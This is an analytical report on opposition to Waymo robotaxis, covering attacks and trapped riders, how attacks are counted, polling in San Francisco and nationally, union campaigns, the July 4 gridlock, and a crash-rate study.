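After the Los Angeles fires, analysts estimated that a burned Waymo costs at least $150,000 to replace. Each egging in Denver cost $67, so the man there would have to egg about 2,250 cars to cost Waymo as much as one person who burns a car with a firework. A count that treated each incident as one attack would still rank Denver's eggings far above the Los Angeles fires.

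### Trapped riders

A Waymo will not drive at a person, so anyone can keep one from moving by standing close in front of it. Covering the sensors also stops the car. In *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car* (Pena, 2024), Scott Moura, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, compared this to blindfolding a driver. Stopping an empty car is a nuisance to the company and the traffic behind, but it can be terrifying for a rider if one is inside.

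In January 2026 Doug Fulop, a technology worker, was riding home through San Francisco at night with two other people when a man crossed in front of their Waymo, turned back and began screaming. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and yelled that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. Fulop called emergency services and Waymo's support line. According to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, Waymo told him it would not direct the car away while somebody was standing nearby and that the riders would be fine with the doors locked. After about six minutes, bystanders began to cheer the attacker on, which distracted him. He moved far enough away for the car to drive off. The police report supported Fulop's account.

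Fulop wanted Waymo to step in when a hostile person threatens riders. He stopped using the service for a while and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy.

A worse attack came four months later, on 9 May 2026, when two men attacked a Waymo at a stoplight in San Francisco's Marina District with Sherman Watson in the front passenger seat. One man kept the car still by grabbing its bumper, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026). As the men climbed on the car and smashed its windows, Watson asked remote support to move it, but support declined. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that he could not sound the horn either. The attack lasted about ten minutes, and Watson thought the men would kill him. He later sought therapy and reported a possible cut from the glass.

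Watson also asked Waymo for the car's video of the attack, but Waymo refused because he had no proper legal basis for the request. The police classified the attack as "malicious mischief", a property crime, and Barmann writes that they could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo wanted to press charges. In the tyre-slashing case, where Waymo itself had reported the damage, prosecutors had video of every incident.

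Some riders took similar experiences more calmly. On a rainy night in February 2024, a person tried to cover the sensors of a Waymo carrying Robert Moreno and his husband. Moreno said they had "literally no control", but he blamed the city's problems, not the company. KQED reported that later that year two men stood in front of Amina Green's Waymo for a few minutes and asked for her phone number. She felt like a "sitting duck", yet still thought a Waymo was safer than a ride-hailing car, because she had had drivers who watched videos at the wheel or made her uncomfortable. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author, sat in a Waymo in Los Angeles for about five minutes while five men on electric bikes banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. He thought a human driver might have panicked and made things worse, and he took comfort in the cameras.

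Of these attackers, only Fulop's is known to have said anything against robotaxis. Green's wanted a phone number, and Sorman-Nilsson thought his were thieves. The stopping rule gives an opportunity to anyone who wants to bother or rob a passenger, whatever they think of self-driving cars.

### Overriding the stop

A taxi driver in Fulop's position would probably have driven away. A robotaxi could do the same only if its software, the rider or a remote worker decided that moving was safe.

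If the software could decide when to push through people, it would have to distinguish an attacker from a child, a drunk or a police officer, with some chance of running that person over. Cruise lost its permits after one of its cars dragged a woman down a street. A robotaxi that pushed through people on purpose would be much harder to defend, and cone protesters would be among the first at risk. The present rule's drawback is that it has no exceptions, so anyone who knows it can use it to stop a car.

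Waymo's software does not let a rider climb into the driver's seat and drive. Riders can see what is happening to them, but they may be drunk, too young to drive or panicking, and a few would use an override because they were late.

A trained remote worker is the best candidate of the three. Waymo's remote staff can already give a car information and directions, according to a CNN report, carried by ABC17 News, about a Waymo blocked by a row of cones in Chandler. But Waymo admitted that an employee's guidance on that car's path had been "improper". A similar mistake while Watson's attacker was holding the bumper could have killed someone, and a worker watching through cameras might easily miss a person crouching beside a wheel.

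It is therefore sensible that Waymo's cars won't drive at people, but harder to justify that they do little else when attacked. Sounding the horn would have put nobody at risk, and a car with clear road behind it could sometimes back away. Neither would stop a determined attacker, but a few people cheering was enough to distract Fulop's attacker.

Waymo has said that such attacks are rare and that staying inside is usually safest. After Moreno's ride in 2024, it advised riders to remain in the car until its staff arrived unless they urgently needed to get out. It called Fulop's experience very unfortunate but a "rare occurrence" and pointed out that its support team had stayed on the phone. The advice has some merit, since none of the riders describes an attacker getting into the car. But locked doors give little protection once the windscreen is gone, as it was in Watson's case and in the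 South of Market attack of August 2025.

Waymo does not seem to have changed the policy. Watson got the same answer in May 2026 that Fulop got in January, and in July Barmann wrote that the company had not done much about the problem.

### Counting the attacks

Such incidents are probably rare, though Waymo has given no figure to support the claim. The company provided 15 million trips in 2025, three times as many as the year before. The press has described six or seven cases of trapped riders since early 2024. Even if the true number were a hundred times higher, it would be only about one in every 30,000 trips.

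Better numbers are hard to get because neither the police nor Waymo nor the federal government seems to publish a count of attacks on robotaxis. The police know only about the incidents people report, which in Denver were seven out of at least 30. Waymo evidently keeps some tally, since it supplied the figure of 30. The release notes for its safety data (Waymo, 2025) list the miles its cars drive in each location and their crashes, matched to the reports that companies must file with federal regulators. Those crashes don't include vandalism such as slashed tyres or egged windows.

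California's collision reports are not a reliable record of vandalism, because even their coverage of collisions is uneven. The Frisc found that Waymo had reported hitting a raccoon and running over a vacuum cleaner, but not a six-car crash in January 2025 that killed a person in another vehicle and damaged the Waymo.

The rate of attacks per mile cannot be calculated because there is no count of attacks, only of miles. By late 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver and were adding about 4 million a week. According to the company, its driverless mileage in San Francisco grew from about 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024. If people had attacked the cars equally often per mile in both years, the number of attacks would have risen almost 200-fold with no change in attitudes. It is therefore unclear from the growing list of incidents whether attacks have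 become more common per mile or there are just more Waymos to attack.

A count of incidents would also be a poor guide to the number of people involved, because one person in San Francisco and one in Denver together appear to be responsible for about 50 of the known attacks.

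## What polls and organised opposition show

Polls are a better guide to public opinion than a list of attacks because they include people who would never attack a car or write to a regulator. Recent polls in San Francisco have found more support for robotaxis than opposition, while national polls have found more opposition than support.

### San Francisco voters

GrowSF, a San Francisco political group that favours robotaxis, has polled the city's voters twice on "allowing fully autonomous, driverless vehicles to operate on San Francisco roads" and carry passengers. In September 2023, 44% supported this and 51% opposed it. By July 2025, support had risen to 67% and opposition had fallen to 29%, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025).

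The polling firm FM3 interviewed 802 voters for the second poll between 10 and 20 July 2025, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The question was neutral and the change is far too large to be sampling error, so GrowSF's preference is a reason to doubt its commentary more than its numbers. GrowSF wrote that the most vocal critics "have been won over by real-world performance", but the poll did not identify those critics, and GrowSF published only supporters' reasons. Of those supporters, 30% said the cars were safer than human drivers.

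GrowSF also leaves out Cruise. Voters answered the first poll a month after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. By the second poll, Cruise had long since stopped carrying passengers in the city, and "driverless vehicles" mostly meant Waymo. Some of the rise may be due to the worse company leaving.

The San Francisco Chronicle polled 1,077 registered voters in 2026, before that year's 4 July gridlock. The newspaper reported, in an article reprinted by Mass Transit, that 42% called self-driving cars "a good thing", 18% were negative, 39% had mixed feelings and 2% were unsure. Progressives were the most sceptical, with 25% in favour, 30% against and 43% with mixed feelings. Among moderates, 54% were in favour and 10% against.

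The difference between 67% support in one poll and 42% in the next does not show that support fell, because the polls asked different questions. GrowSF asked whether the city's streets should be open to robotaxis and offered no middle answer. The Chronicle asked whether self-driving cars were a good thing and let people say they were torn. Somebody with mixed feelings in the Chronicle's poll might well have told GrowSF that they "somewhat support" robotaxis. In GrowSF's poll, 38% strongly supported robotaxis and 16% strongly opposed them, which is close to the Chronicle's results. Opinion may hardly have changed between the two polls, but only a repeat of the same question could confirm that.

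### Los Angeles and the rest of the country

The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between 20 February and 10 May 2026. *Rise of the Machines* (USC Schaeffer Center, 2026) reports that 5% had used a driverless ride-hailing service in the past year, compared with 28% who had used one with a driver. The county is much larger than the area Waymo serves, so the 5% partly reflects where people live.

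In the same survey, 21% of women considered driverless cars safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for Uber and Lyft. Men saw little difference (25% and 23%). Only 9% of all residents considered driverless cars safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any kind of transport, although the gap with Uber and Lyft (12%) was not statistically significant. Most respondents had never ridden in a Waymo, and when they answered about harassment they were probably thinking more about the driver than about the risk of somebody outside trapping the car.

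YouGov has twice asked American citizens whether they would support or oppose "allowing driverless taxis to operate in your city or town". *Driverless Cars* (2025), a poll of 1,164 people on 17–21 September 2025, found 24% in support and 58% opposed. *Driverless Cars* (2026), a poll of 1,112 people on 1–5 May 2026, found 31% in support and 51% opposed. Net support rose from −34 to −20. The margins of error were just under four points, so the rise is probably real but could be much smaller than 14 points.

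In the May poll, 71% of respondents wanted more regulation of driverless cars and 6% wanted less. Job losses and technical malfunctions were the most commonly chosen disadvantages, at 59% each. Only 15% chose "less privacy". This is some evidence that surveillance does not drive public hostility, but the question was about riding in a driverless taxi, not being filmed by one. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about allowing the taxis, so the split between San Francisco's progressives and moderates does not appear between the national parties.

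People can become more willing to ride in robotaxis while becoming less willing to have them around. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' overall impression of the Waymo brand worsened in 2026 even as more of them would consider using it. Someone might dislike the company's effect on taxi drivers and still want to use its cars. Another YouGov poll, of 1,002 American adults, found that 78% would choose a human driver if the price and convenience were the same. Robotaxis could therefore attract many customers by being cheaper or arriving sooner, even if people don't like them much.

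People in other countries are wary too. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 51% of Americans who would keep driverless taxis out of their town, because unease is a weaker reaction than opposition.

### Does familiarity explain the gap?

The most common explanation for San Francisco's unusually strong support is that people stop worrying about robotaxis once they see them every day. Kothari reported in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* that residents of cities with Waymo service were more accepting than people elsewhere. In 2024 the consumer research firm JD Power found that 34% of people who lived in robotaxi cities but had never taken a ride were confident in the technology, compared with 20% of the general population without experience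 of it.

YouGov's regional figures from May 2026 fit this explanation only in part.

| Region | Say driverless taxis operate in their town | Support allowing them | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 8% | 24% | 61% |
| Midwest | 11% | 31% | 49% |
| South | 20% | 30% | 53% |
| West | 31% | 38% | 42% |

The West has the most robotaxis and the most support for them, and the Northeast has the least of both. But people in the South were almost twice as likely as Midwesterners to have robotaxis in their town and were no more supportive. The regional samples are small (216 people in the Midwest), so the table can't establish whether support is higher where there are more robotaxis.

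Income and age could also help explain the gap between cities. Among Americans with family incomes of at least $100,000, 44% supported allowing driverless taxis and 43% opposed it, compared with 27% and 52% among those with incomes below $50,000. People under 30 were evenly divided, while those aged 65 and over opposed it by 65% to 18%. San Francisco is rich and has many technology workers, so it would probably be friendlier to robotaxis than average even if nobody there had seen a Waymo. Companies also have good reason to launch in places that will welcome them.

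The rise within San Francisco is better evidence that familiarity increases support, because the city did not become much richer or younger in two years. Cruise's departure or Waymo's performance could also explain it. Nationally, the share of people who said driverless taxis operated in their town rose from 12% to 19% between the two YouGov polls, and support also rose by seven points. New local service could explain the whole increase only if nearly everyone who gained it switched to supporting driverless taxis. Familiarity probably helps, but something else (or sampling error) must have contributed.

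### Strong opponents and attackers

GrowSF found that 16% of San Francisco voters strongly opposed robotaxis in July 2025. That share of the city's roughly half a million registered voters would be about 80,000 people, or between 60,000 and 100,000 allowing for the margin of error. Prosecutors are known to have charged three people over attacks on Waymo's cars in the city since 2024, about one for every 27,000 strong opponents. They are the boy accused of the Chinatown fire, the suspect in the tyre slashings and the man accused of jumping on cars in South of Market.

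Many attackers were never caught, so far more than three people were involved. But even if a thousand San Franciscans had attacked a robotaxi, and all of them strongly opposed the technology, they would have made up only about 1% of strong opponents. The number of attacks depends on a tiny minority and can change without any shift in public opinion.

News of the attacks would also have given the wrong impression of how public opinion was changing. Strong opposition to robotaxis in San Francisco fell from 35% to 16% between September 2023 and July 2025, while the attacks went from traffic cones to arson and slashed tyres.

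The attackers also differ from the opponents in age and sex. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, women opposed local driverless taxis by 59% to 25%, while men were more evenly split, at 43% to 38%. Older people were the most opposed. The attackers whom police and witnesses have described were mostly men, and the boy charged over the Chinatown fire was a minor. Men commit most vandalism of any kind, so this pattern would be expected if the attacks had more to do with who commits vandalism than with who dislikes robotaxis.

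### Drivers and unions

Rallies and lobbying count as active resistance on the scale that Nordhoff used for autonomous vehicles. Their organisers state their demands, unlike the crowds in Chinatown and Los Angeles. On 9 January 2026, Uber and Lyft drivers rallied outside the CPUC's San Francisco offices while the commission met there to discuss new rules for robotaxis. Newsday (2026) reported that they wanted regulators to take the cars off the streets, citing blocked traffic and pets that the cars had killed. Joseph Augusto, who drives for both companies, made a milder complaint in Transport Topics' *Lyft, Uber Drivers Protest Waymo Robotaxis in San Francisco*. He said he was not against technology, but that the robotaxi companies did not seem to be "held to the same standards as us drivers".

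About two dozen people took part in the gathering. The judge at the hearing acknowledged them but called it "perhaps a rally" rather than a protest, according to the transcript in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026). The gathering did not get the cars removed, and Waymo was still carrying passengers in San Francisco that summer.

The drivers gained larger allies in March. SEIU 1021's *Uber and Lyft drivers join freight, delivery, and San Francisco city* describes a rally they held on the 2nd with the city's firefighters, the Teamsters (freight and delivery workers) and SEIU 1021 (city and county employees). The groups demanded that Waymo stay off the road until there were guarantees on safety, transparency, emergency coordination and jobs. Unlike Uber drivers, firefighters are not going to be replaced by robotaxis. Their union president, Sam Gebler,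 told a Board of Supervisors hearing that month that when the first car in a line of robotaxis gets confused, "the rest turn into paperweights". The supervisors could question Waymo but had no power to grant the unions' demands.

Unions in Boston began their campaign before Waymo offered rides there. In July 2025 Teamsters Local 25, the App Drivers Union and others rallied on the day of a four-hour council hearing, where officials' reactions ranged from scepticism to opposition, according to GBH's *Driverless cars run into resistance at Boston City Council* (2025). By October they had formed the coalition Labor United Against Waymo, which the Teamsters (2025) described as the first mass campaign of its kind outside California.

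The coalition backed a city ordinance that would keep robotaxis out of Boston until the city had studied their effect on ride-hailing drivers' jobs. After the study, each car would still need a human safety operator on board, according to Transport Topics' *Boston Weighs Clampdown on Robotaxis in Threat to Waymo*. That requirement would effectively ban robotaxis permanently, because paying someone to sit in every car would remove most of the savings from eliminating the driver.

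Waymo's spokesperson said that Boston would become the first major city to ban fully autonomous vehicles "based entirely on vibes". The remark is fair about safety, since the operator requirement would apply however well the cars drove, but unfair about jobs, which are a concrete concern and the subject of the proposed study. The proposal was not a fringe one, as its sponsors came from both the progressive and the moderate wings of the council (Claims Journal, 2025). But the council postponed its vote that autumn, The Daily Upside's *Boston Wages War on Waymo* reported, so at that point the unions had delayed the decision but not won it.

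### The power cut and the Fourth of July

Two breakdowns in San Francisco did more than the rallies to change the city government's attitude. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across the city, and Waymos stalled. The Chronicle wrote that hundreds were stuck at intersections because they could not navigate without working lights.

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to see fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymos got stuck in the traffic, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). One with passengers inside drove over a lit firework. More than 30 blocked the show's only car park for hours, and shuttle buses could not get through. No injuries were reported.

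Waymo was only partly to blame for the gridlock. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, points out that more people arrived than the city expected, many of them in their own cars. The transit agency apologised for its own failures that night, including bus queues half a mile long. Uber, which blamed Waymo in a letter, is a competitor. Still, a car that stops and cannot be moved is worse in a jam than one whose driver can pull over, and dozens of driverless cars can fail at once for the same reason.

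Mayor Daniel Lurie had supported Waymo, and in 2025 he welcomed its cars onto Market Street, which had been closed to private cars (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026). On 16 July 2026 he wrote to California's transportation secretary that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough". He wanted companies to prove that their cars could handle large crowds before deploying them at major events, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). He also asked for a working manual override, because the one meant for public safety crews had reportedly failed on 4 July.

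Waymo replied that it had successfully supported other big events and would keep working with the city. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, told ABC7 that keeping robotaxis away from major events could help in the short term but was not a permanent solution, since people such as night-shift cleaners still need to get home. Lurie could not have ordered robotaxis to stay away himself and could only ask the state to do so.

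Twelve days after Lurie's letter, Bay Area congressman Kevin Mullin introduced a bill that would require a round-the-clock hotline for public officials and let them issue "geofence notices", which tell robotaxis to stay out of an area during an emergency. His office's *Rep. Mullin Introduces Bill to Standardize Autonomous Vehicles Protocol During Emergencies* (2026) lists Lurie and the city's fire and police chiefs among those who joined him for the announcement. The Transport Workers Union also supports the bill, according to its newsletter (TWU).

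The bill might not have prevented the 4 July gridlock. GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026) explains that it largely copies California rules on hotlines and geofencing, which had already taken effect on 1 July. A hotline is of limited use once a car has run out of power in the road. The bill would also have federal regulators write minimum national standards, but according to PolicyRisk's summary, they would have two years to do so and companies would have another year to comply. Even if Congress had passed the bill at once, those standards might not have applied until 2029.

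Mullin complained that companies had treated public officials as "guinea pigs", the phrase Safe Street Rebel used about residents in 2023. But his remedy is better coordination with emergency crews, which would not give residents a say in whether robotaxis operate or protect drivers' jobs.

### What the crash record can answer

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, published the results of a study of Waymo's crashes five days before Mullin announced his bill. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

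Robotaxi and human crash records were hard to compare because robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage to federal regulators, while people report only about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents from the companies' reports for 2021–24, then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. At the human rate, it would have had about 200.

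The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, where most of the complaints have come from, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for humans, though the sample was small. The result depends partly on the researchers' judgement of what people would report, and it covers only Waymo, because the other companies do not publish their mileage. The data also end in 2024, before most of Waymo's growth, and fifty million miles is too few to compare deaths.

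Still, a difference of 68% is large, and it contradicts what most Americans believe. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in than a driverless car, and 7% thought the driverless car was safer. People who oppose robotaxis because they expect more crashes have good reason to reconsider.

The study is much less relevant to the other objections. If a Waymo stops at a dark traffic light and blocks an ambulance without crashing, the delay does not appear in the crash rate, however much harm it does. A good safety record also makes things worse for drivers worried about their jobs, because it gives cities a reason to let robotaxis replace them sooner.

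A low crash rate also doesn't show that residents agreed to the cars. Their lack of consent is a weak argument for banning only robotaxis, because nobody asked them to consent to human drivers either, and those drivers crash more often. It is more relevant to who should decide whether robotaxis are allowed. The city's government opposed the expansion that the CPUC approved in August 2023, and GrowSF's poll a month later found that 51% of voters opposed having robotaxis on the streets at all. By 2025 two thirds were in favour, but the state still made the decision.
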